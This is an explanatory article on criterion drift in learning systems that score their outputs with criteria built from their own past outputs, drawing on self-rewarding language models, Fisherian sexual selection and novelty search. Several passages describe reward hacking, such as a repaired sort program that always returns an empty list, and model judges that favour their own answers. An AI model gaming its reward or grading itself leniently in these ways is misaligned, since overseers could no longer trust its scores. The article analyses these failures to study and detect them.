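# Drift in systems whose evaluation criteria are computed from their own past outputs

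## How a system comes to be judged by its own past outputs

Many machine-learning systems learn by producing outputs that a rule or a model scores. Training then changes the system so that its later outputs score higher. The scoring rule usually stays the same while the system changes. For example, a program that learns to read handwritten digits is scored against the same correct answers throughout training. Some systems instead compute their scoring rule, wholly or partly, from their own past outputs, so the rule changes along with the system. The change in the rule may be useful, or it may be criterion drift, a change that lowers the rule's agreement with the standard people intended.

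A standard can depend on the work it is used to judge, as when a teacher grades an exam on a curve. Suppose two classes of twenty students each take a test. One teacher passes everyone who scores at least 60, and the other passes the top ten, whatever their marks. If every student had forgotten some of the material and scored 15 points lower, the students in the first class who would have scored between 60 and 74 would fail, and their teacher could see from the pass list that something had gone wrong. In the second class the same ten students would pass, and the pass list would not show the decline because the standard would have fallen with the marks.

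When an exam is graded on a curve, the students' work sets only the cut-off. The teacher still writes the questions and the answer key, and decides that half the class will pass. If the teacher used the best students' answers from last year as this year's answer key, almost the whole standard would come from students, and any mistake that last year's best students shared would count as correct.

### The loop

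Call the part of a system that produces outputs the generator. It may be a language model, or a population of robot controllers that evolves by mutation and selection. Call the rule or model that scores the outputs the criterion. Training runs in rounds, numbered t:

1. The generator produces a batch of outputs.
2. These join the history H(t), which holds everything the system has produced up to and including round t.
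3. The system recomputes the criterion: C(t) = f(H(t), A).
4. Training or selection changes the generator so that it scores better under C(t), and the next round begins.

C(t) is the criterion in force in round t, and f is the function that turns H(t) and A into a scoring rule. The anchor, A, is anything that shapes the criterion and that the system's outputs cannot change, such as human labels, a frozen scoring model or a program that checks proofs. In the curved classroom, H(t) is the pile of scripts, A is the answer key together with the decision to pass half the class, and f ranks the marks and sets the pass mark at the tenth highest. The criterion is self-computed if H(t) makes any difference to it; otherwise it is the same in every round and the system is an ordinary one.

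An output therefore affects the system twice. It earns a score, and later, as part of the history, it helps decide what other outputs must do to earn theirs. (Some systems score round t with a criterion built from the history up to round t − 1. The delay changes nothing important.)

Past outputs can shape a system's evaluation criterion even if the system keeps no record of them. For example, training a language model on its own earlier answers changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the model then grades its own answers, it uses those same weights, so the earlier answers affect how it grades.

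Versions of the equation appear in work on particular systems. *BR-NS* (2021), a paper on evolutionary search for new behaviours, labels the scoring function with the generation number because the score depends on an archive of past outputs that changes from one generation to the next. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match. It pairs a solver, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as editing spreadsheets, with a grader, a second agent that scores the work and writes a critique of it. *DUET* also uses H for the history, which records each round's tasks, outcomes, scores and revisions. An update program reads the latest results and the history, then revises the grader's instructions in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's in even-numbered rounds. The underlying language models never change, so they belong to the anchor, as does a set of labelled examples used to decide which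 version of each agent to keep and when to stop.

How much an anchor constrains the criterion depends on how f uses it. *EvoRubric* (2026), a method for training models on open-ended writing, scores each answer against a fixed list of requirements and further requirements that the model devises as it trains, so the fixed list affects every score. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) searches for better agents and better evaluators of those agents at the same time. At set checkpoints, a new evaluator can replace the old one only by beating it on a test built around the anchor, a fixed set of objective or human labels. In DUET, the labels are not used to make revisions. When Gao and colleagues dropped the labelled examples and ran it for a fixed number of rounds, performance was comparable, which suggests that this part of the anchor contributed little on their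 tasks.

The systems covered in the following sections differ mainly in which part of the criterion they rebuild as they go.

| Kind of system | What it computes from past outputs | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | How different a new output is from earlier ones | The behaviour descriptor (the few numbers that summarise what an output does) and the measure of distance |
| Quality-diversity search | The best result so far among outputs that behave alike, which a newcomer has to beat | The measure of performance and, usually, the behaviour descriptor |
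| Co-evolved problems | Which problems the solvers face next | The rules for making problems and, usually, the test of whether a solver has succeeded |
| Self-grading language models | The grader, which is the model itself after training on its own earlier verdicts | Human-written starting examples and the scoring instructions |
| Agreement or confidence rewards | The answer the model gives most often, or how sure the model is of its answer | The questions and the rule for comparing answers |

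The rows can overlap. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which one model writes problems and another learns to solve them by being rewarded for matching its own majority answer, so the system produces both the questions and the marks.

### Terms from machine learning

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for learning by trial and error. An agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the action was. Its policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the goal as finding the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. Lambert's (2025) simplest example, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is a thermostat. The situation is the room temperature, the action is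 switching the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy starts as random switching and, after many attempts, becomes something like "on below 70, off above".

For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The reward usually covers a whole response and doesn't come from a measuring instrument. In the standard method, as Lambert describes it, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. This is a proxy reward because it stands in for the quality people want. Training can raise the proxy without raising the quality, which is called reward hacking.

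Those comparisons are built from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label for which response is better. A person or a model can supply the label.

Training on a proxy reward usually includes a brake. Designers keep a copy of the model from before training, the reference model, and penalise the policy for moving away from it. They measure the movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives to response y, and q(y) the probability that the reference model gives it. Then

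KL = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses. The value is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model finds unlikely. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy has moved to 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the policy has gone all the way to one answer, it is about 0.69.

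The policy then maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β is a number the designer picks. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical comparison of these training methods, gives the best policy for a fixed reward r in closed form:

p(y) = q(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Take the two equally likely answers again, and let one earn a reward of 1 and the other 0. With β = 1, the best policy gives the rewarded answer 73 per cent. With β = 0.1 it gives that answer more than 99.99 per cent. The penalty slows the policy down, in other words, but has no bearing on whether the rewarded answer was the right one. In a loop of many rounds there is a further choice to make. If each round takes the previous round's model as its reference, the penalty limits the size of each step and puts no direct limit on the total distance.

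Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from reading the same formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes r(y) = β log( p(y) / q(y) ) + β log Z. The term with Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when one response is compared with another. What remains is a margin between the winner w and the loser l of a preference pair:

m = β log( p(w) / q(w) ) − β log( p(l) / q(l) ).

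DPO updates the policy to raise m, with larger updates when the loser is ahead and smaller ones once the winner leads. This removes the need for a separate reward model. It also means that DPO treats the mark on each pair as correct, so when a model supplies the marks, the policy learns that model's mistakes too.

A language model that scores outputs is called a judge, and it needs only a prompt. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompt the judge to read a question and a response, justify a verdict in up to 100 words, and award up to five points on a scale from bare relevance to expert quality. Lambert reports findings that judges are inconsistent and that they prefer their own responses to those of other models. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while data from models has little noise and a lot of bias. Noise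 tends to average out over a large dataset but bias does not, so judges' preference for their own responses is the more worrying fault in a system that will train on its own verdicts many times.

### Why people build such loops

One reason to judge a system by its own past outputs is that a fixed objective can mislead the search. *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz, 2019) distinguishes the objective, which is what people want, from the objective function, which is the score that the search maximizes. For example, a robot scored on its straight-line distance to the exit of a maze can get stuck behind a wall near the exit, with a long route still to travel. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues that this risk grows with the ambition of the goal.

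Human labels for training language models are expensive. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement in 2026 costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a judgement from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. This saving favours AI judges in general, since a frozen judge is as cheap as one that changes. The case for updating the judge during training rests on a separate concern, that human labels and frozen reward models may limit how good the trained model can become. Yuan and colleagues give this as their motive, and He and colleagues add that reliable correct answers become harder to obtain as models reach or pass human experts.

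The most recent work adds a reason that applies even where labels are plentiful. As a solver improves, its errors become less obvious, and finding them in otherwise plausible work takes close inspection. Gao and colleagues formally define the ideal grader for a solver as the one that most faithfully evaluates the outputs that solver tends to produce. When the solver changes, its outputs change and so does the ideal grader, so a grader that was good enough at the start may no longer be.

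Some evidence suggests that changing the criterion helps. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, Iacob and colleagues evolved a code reviewer alongside the agent that wrote the code. The agent passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, against 75.0 per cent for a search whose evaluation stayed fixed. But the agent also faced the benchmark's own tests throughout, so the result shows that a changing criterion can help alongside a fixed one, not that it can replace one. In scientific writing, where no benchmark existed, the acceptance rate of the system's papers rose from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent, but the panel that accepted them consisted of AI reviewers.

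Better outputs are weak evidence that the criterion used to produce them is valid. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, discusses a system that evolves its own evaluation metrics against fixed reference examples, and the effect of removing those examples. In the survey's reading, improvement in the agents' skills does not by itself establish that the evolved metric is valid.

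## What counts as drift, and what does not

To find out whether a criterion is still valid, someone has to test the criterion itself, apart from the outputs it has helped to produce. Suppose people collect 200 pairs of answers and mark the better answer in each pair by the standard they intend. They then have the criterion from each round choose within the same pairs. Its agreement in round t is

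a(t) = (pairs on which C(t) picks the answer that people marked) / (all pairs).

Criterion drift is a fall in a(t) over time.

If C(0) agrees with people on 160 of 200 pairs and C(5) on 140, agreement has fallen from 80 to 70 per cent. Some of that drop could be luck. Suppose C(5) gets 30 pairs wrong that C(0) got right, and gets 10 right that C(0) got wrong. Luck alone would make those two counts roughly equal, with a typical difference of about six (the square root of 40). The actual difference is 20, so luck is a poor explanation for the drop.

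The pairs and the marks have to stay the same, because agreement could fall if the pairs got harder or the markers changed their minds, even with no change in the criterion. The pairs also have to stay out of training, or the criterion could be fitted to these 200 verdicts and get worse on other pairs.

### Changes that resemble drift

Some criteria are meant to change as outputs accumulate, and that change is not drift. In novelty search, a behaviour scores highly when it first appears and poorly once the archive of past outputs holds many like it. The lower score is correct because the intended standard is "unlike anything seen so far". A fair test for drift compares the criterion's ratings with the judgements of people who have seen the same archive. The criterion would be drifting if it increasingly rated behaviours as new that those people found familiar.

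A criterion can also move towards the intended standard. If C(5) had agreed with people on 175 pairs, the loop would have improved its own grader. The checkpoint tests in the Red Queen Gödel Machine are meant to allow only this kind of change.

Reward hacking does not require a change in the criterion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In some of them, the scoring rule rewarded something other than what the experimenters intended. Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their speed over the ground, hoping for new ways of walking, and got tall, rigid bodies that picked up speed by falling over. In another case, an automatic repair system worked on a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the output was in order. The "repaired" program always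 returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. Both scoring rules were flawed from the start and never changed, and evolution produced the outputs that exposed the flaws.

In a system whose criterion changes, reward hacking and drift can look the same, since scores rise and outputs get worse in both. To tell them apart, people can judge a sample of recent outputs themselves, then score it with both the old criterion, C(0), and the current one, C(5). If C(0) makes the same mistakes as C(5), the generator's outputs are exploiting a weakness that was in the criterion from the start. If C(0) judges the sample correctly and C(5) doesn't, the criterion has drifted. Both can happen at once.

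Model collapse is a fault in the generator's training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that set, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. A small calculation shows how this can happen. If you draw 100 random samples from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat the process with each new curve, each fit shrinks the expected variance by one per cent, because a finite sample tends to miss the extremes. After 100 rounds, about 37 per cent of the variance is left.

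Later work made the result look less inevitable. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the damage depends on throwing the old data away. When each generation's text joined the original data instead of replacing it, the error stayed bounded. In either version nothing scores the outputs, so there is no criterion to drift. The two problems can still meet in a model that grades its own answers, since a model that has lost rare content may also grade it badly. (In work on label-free reinforcement learning, "collapse" has another meaning: the proxy reward is near its maximum while true accuracy has fallen sharply.)

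People's standards also change. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks on language-model outputs. The practitioners needed criteria before they could grade, but grading led them to revise their criteria, and some of the final criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. The paper calls this "criteria drift", which is easily confused with "criterion drift", a change in the machine's scoring rule. Keeping people's old marks makes it possible to tell the two apart. If C(5) agrees with the old marks as well as C(0) did but agrees less well with the new ones, the human standard has changed.

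### When the standard changes or nobody can apply it

Sometimes people have good reasons to change a standard. Suppose a hospital grades a chatbot's answers about medicines, and new trials show that the safe dose of a drug is lower than previously thought. A criterion that now scores the lower dose higher will no longer match last year's marks, and that would count as drift under a mechanical reading of the definition. The remedy is to mark the whole set again under the new standard and retest both criteria on it, which may show that C(0) is the worse of the two.

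This leaves a loophole, because the system's outputs may have caused the people to change their minds. A reviewer who has read a thousand confident, well-formatted answers may come to expect confidence and formatting. We cannot use an agreement score to distinguish that kind of revision from the hospital's. The hospital's revision is different because the hospital can point to trials that would have been equally good evidence if the chatbot had never existed. Where nobody can give a reason of that kind, it seems best to report agreement with both sets of marks.

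The definition is harder to apply in a domain where no human verdict exists, but it still works if something else can supply the verdict or if the verdict will come later. A proof checker can determine whether a 5,000-page formal proof is valid even if nobody has read it, and a prediction about next year's weather can be checked next year.

In other cases there may be no settled standard. People may have no view on which of two alien-looking simulated ecosystems is more interesting, even after a long look. Agreement is then undefined, so claims that the criterion has or hasn't drifted have no content. Movement can still be measured, as the share m of fixed pairs on which C(0) and C(5) choose differently. If there is a right answer that nobody can yet supply, movement also gives a lower bound on error. One of the two criteria must be wrong on each pair where they disagree, so their error rates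 add up to at least m. With m = 0.3, at least one of them is wrong on 15 per cent of pairs or more, but m can't be used to tell which.

### A male trait and a female preference

Evolutionary biology has the clearest mathematical account of runaway. R.A. Fisher proposed in the early twentieth century that extravagant male ornaments, such as the peacock's tail, evolve together with the female preference for them. A female who chooses a long-tailed male tends to have sons with long tails and daughters who prefer long tails. Genes for the tail and genes for the preference therefore end up in the same individuals. *On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection* (Veller, Muralidhar and Haig, 2020) explains that when a preference gene leads a female to choose a long-tailed male, it often helps a copy of itself. When the tail spreads, the preference spreads with it, even if the preference does not benefit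 the female.

Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model, in *Sexual selection and the evolution of female choice*, has one gene for the ornament and one for the preference. A share t of the population carries the ornament gene and a share p carries the preference gene. Ornamented males survive only 1 − s times as often as plain ones. Females without the preference mate at random, while choosy females favour an ornamented male over a plain one by odds of a to 1. After the extra deaths, the ornamented share of adult males is T = t(1 − s) / (1 − st). The ornament holds steady when these males win exactly a share t of all matings:

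p · aT / (1 − T + aT) + (1 − p) · T = t.

Solving for p gives a straight line of equilibria, which Kuijper, Pen and Weissing (2012) derive in the supplement to *A Guide to Sexual Selection Theory*:

p = s [1 + t(a(1 − s) − 1)] / [(1 − s)(a − 1)].

With s = 0.2 and a = 3, this becomes p = 0.125 (1 + 1.4t). The ornament can spread from rarity only if more than 12.5 per cent of females are choosy. If more than 30 per cent are, it spreads to all males. The outcome depends on how common the preference happens to be at the start, and the ornament reduces males' chance of survival by a fifth in every case.

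Frequencies can't go above 100 per cent, so a tail can't keep getting longer in this model. Mead and Arnold (2004) note in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* that models with one gene for each trait cannot produce the runaway that made Fisher's idea famous. The line also depends partly on Kirkpatrick's assumption that each individual has one copy of each gene. Veller and colleagues report that stable lines are absent from most versions in which individuals carry two copies, as animals do.

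### Lande's equations

Russell Lande's *Models of speciation by sexual selection on polygenic traits* (1981) treats both characters as continuous and affected by many genes. The version below follows Uyeda, Arnold and colleagues, in *Drift Promotes Speciation by Sexual Selection* (2009). Let z be the average male ornament, say tail length, and y the average tail length that females most prefer. Males survive best at length θ. The total selection on the ornament is

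β = (θ − z)/ω² + (y − z)/ν².

The first term is natural selection, which favours the length best for survival, and the second is female choice, which favours the preferred length. Large values of ω² or ν² mean weak selection of the corresponding kind. Each generation the averages change by

Δz = ½Gβ and Δy = ½Bβ.

G is the genetic variance of the ornament, and B is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference. The factors of one half appear because each trait is expressed in only one sex. The equation for y has no term for direct selection on the preference, so the preference changes only because the ornament does.

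Both averages stop changing when β = 0. Writing α for ν²/ω², that condition rearranges to

y = (1 + α)z − αθ,

which is again a line of equilibria. At every point on it, the mating advantage of a longer tail exactly cancels the survival cost.

To see whether a population approaches the line, let d = y − (1 + α)z + αθ be its vertical distance from it. Multiplying β by ν² gives the same expression, so d = ν²β. Substituting the changes in y and z shows that one generation multiplies d by

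1 + (G / 2ν²) · (B/G − (1 + α)).

The ratio B/G is how far the preference moves for each unit that the ornament moves. If B/G is less than 1 + α, the multiplier is below one and the population settles on the line, provided selection is weak enough that the population doesn't overshoot. If B/G is greater than 1 + α, the preference moves too fast for the ornament to catch up, and the population's distance from the line grows by a constant percentage each generation, which is called runaway.

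This example uses ω² = 25 and ν² = 5, as Uyeda and colleagues did in their simulations, so α = 0.2 and the threshold is 1.2. It also sets θ = 0 and G = 0.3, and measures everything in standard deviations of the male ornament. The population starts with z = 0, the best length for survival, and y = 1. Selection in the first generation is β = 1/5 = 0.2, which lengthens the average tail by ½ × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03. With weak coupling (B = 0.24), B/G is 0.8, which is below the threshold, and the distance from the line shrinks by 1.2 per cent a generation. With strong coupling (B = 0.45), B/G is 1.5, which is above the threshold, and the distance grows by 0.9 per cent a generation.

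| Generation | Ornament, weak coupling | Preference, weak coupling | Ornament, strong coupling | Preference, strong coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 |

The weakly coupled population settles at z = 2.5 and y = 3, two and a half standard deviations from the tail length best for survival. If survival is the intended standard, the average preference can be tested on four fixed males with ornaments of 0, 1, 2 and 3. At the start, the preference agrees with survival on four of the six pairs and ties on a fifth. By generation 200, it is wrong on all six under both weak and strong coupling. So a loop can drift a long way without running away, and a low agreement score doesn't show which has happened. The size of successive changes does show this, since between generations 100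 and 200 the preference moved by 0.4 under weak coupling and by almost 18 under strong coupling.

It is uncertain how often real populations meet the runaway condition. Mead and Arnold think stable outcomes may be the most common in nature, because they need less extreme genetic values. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* (2014) let the genetic values arise within simulations and then checked whether they met Lande's condition. Under one of its models of preference, no run met it.

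### Why a cost to being choosy matters

On a stable line, nothing holds a population at a particular point. If the weakly coupled population had started with a preference of 0.4, it would have stopped at z = 1. Chance can also move a population along the line after it arrives. Biologists call this genetic drift, which is random change between generations in a finite population, and it need not involve a worsening criterion. A formula of Lande's, quoted by Uyeda and colleagues, gives the expected spread. If identical populations with the weak coupling above each had an effective size of 1,000 and a genetic variance of 0.9 for the preference, their average tail lengths would differ with a standard deviation of about 2.1 after 1,000 generations.

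All this freedom comes from the assumption that preferences are free. Choosing takes time and energy, though, and may expose a female to predators. Suppose a female with preference y survives with probability proportional to exp(−cy²/2), so that females with no taste for long tails do best. With H for the genetic variance of the preference, the equations become

Δz = ½(Gβ − Bcy) and Δy = ½(Bβ − Hcy).

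Without a cost, β = 0 was enough to stop both changes, and one condition on two unknowns leaves a line. With a cost, both changes stop only if y = 0 as well (unless the genetic correlation is perfect), which leaves a single point. In the example, that point is z = 0, where there is no exaggeration. Kuijper and colleagues stress that any cost has this effect, however small.

When c is small, however, its effect is slow. With c = 0.001, a female with a preference of 3 loses less than half a per cent of her chance of survival, and the weakly coupled population takes roughly 600 generations to lose half its exaggeration. The same c would not stop the strongly coupled population, which runs away from the single point as it ran away from the line. Stopping it requires c above about 0.02, at which a female with a preference of 3 loses more than 8 per cent of her chance of survival.

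Because of results like these, many biologists once believed that costly choice rules out extravagant ornaments. Mead and Arnold review later models that contradict this. In some, ornament and preference grow and shrink in an endless cycle. In others, biased mutation makes the exaggeration last. Mutations damage the ornament more often than they enhance it, so a choosy female keeps gaining by avoiding males with damaged ornaments.

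### Singers and critics

*On Computational Models of the Evolution of Music* (Miranda, Kirby and Todd, 2003) describes a computer model, built by Peter Todd and Gregory Werner, in which simulated males compose tunes and simulated females judge them. Each male carries a tune of 32 notes drawn from two octaves. Each female carries a 24-by-24 table of which notes she expects to follow each note. She hears a random selection of males, mates with the one whose tune scores highest, and has one child, which inherits a mixture of both parents' tunes and tables with some mutations. A male may father many children or none, depending on how many females choose him.

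Of the scoring rules that Todd and Werner tried, the one that rewarded surprise gave the most interesting results. For each step in a tune, the score is the probability the female gave to the note she most expected minus the probability she gave to the note she heard. If, after A, she expects E with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.1, hearing E scores 0 and hearing C scores 0.7. Random tunes do badly because a note can't violate a strong expectation unless the note before it set one up. The winning tunes repeatedly led up to a familiar step and then continued with a different note.

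In *Too many love songs* (1997), Werner and Todd report that the tunes kept changing over the generations while the population stayed diverse. Variety was greatest and innovation fastest when females combined inherited preferences with a desire for surprise. Both also increased when females chose from a small pool of males. For anyone studying why animal songs are so varied, this turnover is the intended result.

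Todd and Werner's system would look different to someone who wanted pleasant melodies from it. They filled the first female critics' tables with probabilities taken from folk tunes, so the critics began with a trace of human taste. After that, the tables passed from parent to child with mutations, and nothing renewed the link to the folk tunes. One could test for drift by having critics from the first and five-hundredth generations choose between real folk tunes and scrambled copies.

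### How far the biology carries over to trained models

The closest match is a language model that grades its own answers. The answers correspond to the ornament and the grades to the preference, and the two are coupled because the same weights produce both. Suppose the grades slightly favour long answers. Training then makes the answers longer, and if it also strengthens the preference for length, the next round favours length even more.

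*Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* (2021) restates Lande's condition for a slightly different kind of preference. Runaway follows when the coupling multiplied by the strength of sexual selection exceeds the strength of natural selection. For a trained model, the coupling is how far the verdicts shift when the answers shift by one unit. The strength of sexual selection is how hard the verdicts push on the answers, and the strength of natural selection is how hard anything outside the loop pushes back. The KL penalty is one such outside force, but if its reference model is replaced every round, the optimum θ in effect follows the population and the restoring force disappears.

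The cost of choosiness suggests that it matters whether an anchor acts on the answers or on the verdicts. An anchor that restrains only the answers resembles natural selection on the tail, and can leave a whole line of resting points, most of them wrong. An anchor that corrects the verdicts, for example by training the judge on human labels in every round, resembles a cost on the preference. It leaves one resting point, which the designers can place at the human standard. The strongly coupled population suggests that a real correction can still be too weak. This is an analogy, and an experiment on the system in question would be better evidence.

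In biology, choosy mating reliably builds a coupling between a trait and the preference for it. No such mechanism guarantees that training a model on long answers will make it rate long answers higher, so engineers have to measure the coupling, which could be close to zero. With a frozen judge it is exactly zero, which rules out runaway but not reward hacking. In novelty search it is negative, because producing a behaviour lowers the scores of similar behaviours later.

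Lande's model also holds the genetic variance constant, so longer tails are always available for selection to favor. Training often narrows the range of a model's answers, which leaves less variation for the feedback to amplify. Many rewards also have a ceiling. When a model is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, the score can't rise any further once every answer is the same. This kind of runaway ends with one variant everywhere, whether or not it was the better one, as happens with Kirkpatrick's ornament.

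## Novelty as the criterion: novelty search

In novelty search, the coupling between outputs and criterion counteracts runaway. Lehman and Stanley (2008) proposed the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* for problems on which a fixed objective misdirects the search. Three years later, they tested it at greater length on mazes and a walking robot.

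### When the objective misleads the search

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions. It scores them, lets the best reproduce with small random changes, discards the worst and repeats. The score, called fitness, usually measures closeness to the objective.

This works well when every step towards a solution raises the score. On a deceptive problem, some necessary steps lower it. The maze robot stuck behind a wall near the exit, for example, has to move away from the exit to get round the wall. A mutant that starts to move away scores lower and leaves no offspring, so the population stays where it is. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate behaviours stepping stones. They compare the problem to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like getting more stuck.

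Researchers had other remedies for deception. Some trained candidates on a series of increasingly difficult tasks, but this requires someone who already knows which intermediate tasks lead to the goal. Others added rules to keep the population varied but still ranked candidates by the objective, so a deceptive objective could still misdirect the search.

### Scoring an output by its distance from earlier ones

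Novelty search keeps reproduction and mutation as they are and replaces the fitness score. One round goes like this:

1. Each candidate acts in its environment, and the system records its behaviour descriptor. For a maze robot, this is the pair of coordinates where it finished.
2. The system finds the k descriptors closest to the new one, looking in both the current population and the archive.
3. The candidate's novelty is its average distance from those k neighbours.
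4. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, the archive stores the descriptor permanently.
5. The most novel candidates reproduce.

Written out, the novelty of a descriptor x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [ dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ) ],

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley describe this as a measure of sparseness, because it is high where few earlier outputs lie nearby. They set k to 15. In the 2008 version the threshold also depended on what the search had produced. It fell by 5 per cent if 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and rose by 20 per cent if more than four candidates entered in that time.

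In a small example, behaviours lie on a line, k = 2, and only archived outputs count as neighbours. The archive holds {0, 1, 5}. An output at 6 is 1 away from 5 and 5 away from 1, so it scores 3. An output at 3 would score 2. Once the archive has stored the 6, a second output at 6 has neighbours at distances 0 and 1, so it scores 0.5. The output at 3 still scores 2, so the search now favours the gap between 1 and 5.

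The second output at 6 was identical to the first and scored lower only because the history H(t) had gained an entry. The system also checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, but it uses that check only to determine when to stop.

### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley ran novelty search and fitness search with identical settings except for the score. Both used NEAT, an algorithm that evolves neural networks by starting small and adding nodes and connections. The networks controlled a maze robot with six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal. Fitness search rewarded finishing near the goal, and novelty search rewarded finishing somewhere new. A control version gave every robot a random score.

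| Maze | Runs per method | Solved by novelty search | Solved by fitness search | Solved with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | Not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, compared with 56,334 for fitness search. The hard maze has cul-de-sacs that end near the goal, and the route to the goal leads through places that score much worse. On that maze, selecting by the objective worked no better than selecting by random scores.

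The second task was walking. A simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to move as far as it could, and its only inputs were whether each foot was touching the ground. Fitness search, which rewarded distance, can easily produce robots that fall as far forward as possible, and falling is a poor starting point for learning to walk. Over 50 runs of each method, robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for fitness search. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness search travelled 6.8. Only three of the 50 fitness runs got beyond four metres. More than 40 per cent of fitness runs ended with robots that took fewer than four steps, whereas 80 per cent of novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait.

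Because only the score changed, these experiments are good evidence that an objective can be a worse guide than no objective. They are weaker evidence of how much novelty achieves on its own, since Lehman and Stanley had already decided which differences between robots would count as novel.

### The descriptor carries the human intent

A maze robot's final position leaves out its route, its speed and the direction it faces. It is a sensible descriptor because the person who chose it knew that solving a maze means getting to a place. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* that if the descriptor were the robot's final orientation, a robot turning on the spot could produce every possible behaviour without exploring the maze. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes more generally that the exploration, the diversity and the eventual reward all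 rely on the practitioner's beliefs.

Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of descriptor matters by running novelty search on the hard maze with several alternatives. One recorded the robot's position 200 times during the run, giving 400 numbers instead of two, and performance did not drop significantly. Others divided the maze into a grid and treated all robots that finished in the same square as identical. Even a four-by-four grid, which allows only 16 distinct behaviours, led to solutions, though the search took about three times as long.

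Using the distance to the goal as the descriptor was much more harmful, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. This descriptor gives the same value to a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right path if they are equally far from the goal. Once the archive holds the dead end, the robot on the right path scores as familiar, even though it is a stepping stone to the goal. The grids also merge different behaviours, but only those that finish close together. So a very coarse descriptor can still work if it distinguishes stepping stones from dead ends.

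In the walking experiment, the behaviour descriptor recorded how far the robot's centre of mass had moved after each second, with the distances squared to match the fitness function. On a squared scale, walks of 3 and 4 metres differ by 7, while walks of 0 and 1 metre differ by 1. A new behaviour far from the start could therefore get a higher novelty score than one nearby that differed by as many metres from earlier behaviours. The descriptor thus favoured distance, although the novelty formula itself is agnostic about which gaits are good, as Lehman and Stanley describe the method.

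In standard novelty search, the descriptor is fixed, so this part of the criterion may be wrong from the beginning but can't drift. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) notes that designing a descriptor by hand requires prior knowledge of the system and the task. Some newer methods avoid this work by learning the descriptor from past outputs, which allows it to drift.

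### Towards even coverage

Novelty search tends to spread its outputs evenly if it runs for long enough. Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, argue that it eventually behaves like uniform random search in the space of behaviours. Crowded regions score poorly, so the search moves to emptier ones, which then fill up.

This is useful because nobody can sample behaviours directly. An experimenter can pick the weights of a robot's neural network at random, but cannot tell in advance where the robot will go, and most robots with random weights may hit the nearest wall. Novelty search can also only change the weights, but it samples destinations more evenly.

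Uniform coverage also gives a rough estimate of search time. If a target fills 1 per cent of the behaviour space, a uniform search hits it after 100 evaluations on average. If it fills 0.01 per cent, the average is 10,000, and near misses don't reduce that number. But the coverage is uniform only in the descriptor's own units. If walks of up to 10 metres were spread evenly over squared distance, from 0 to 100, half would be longer than 7.1 metres.

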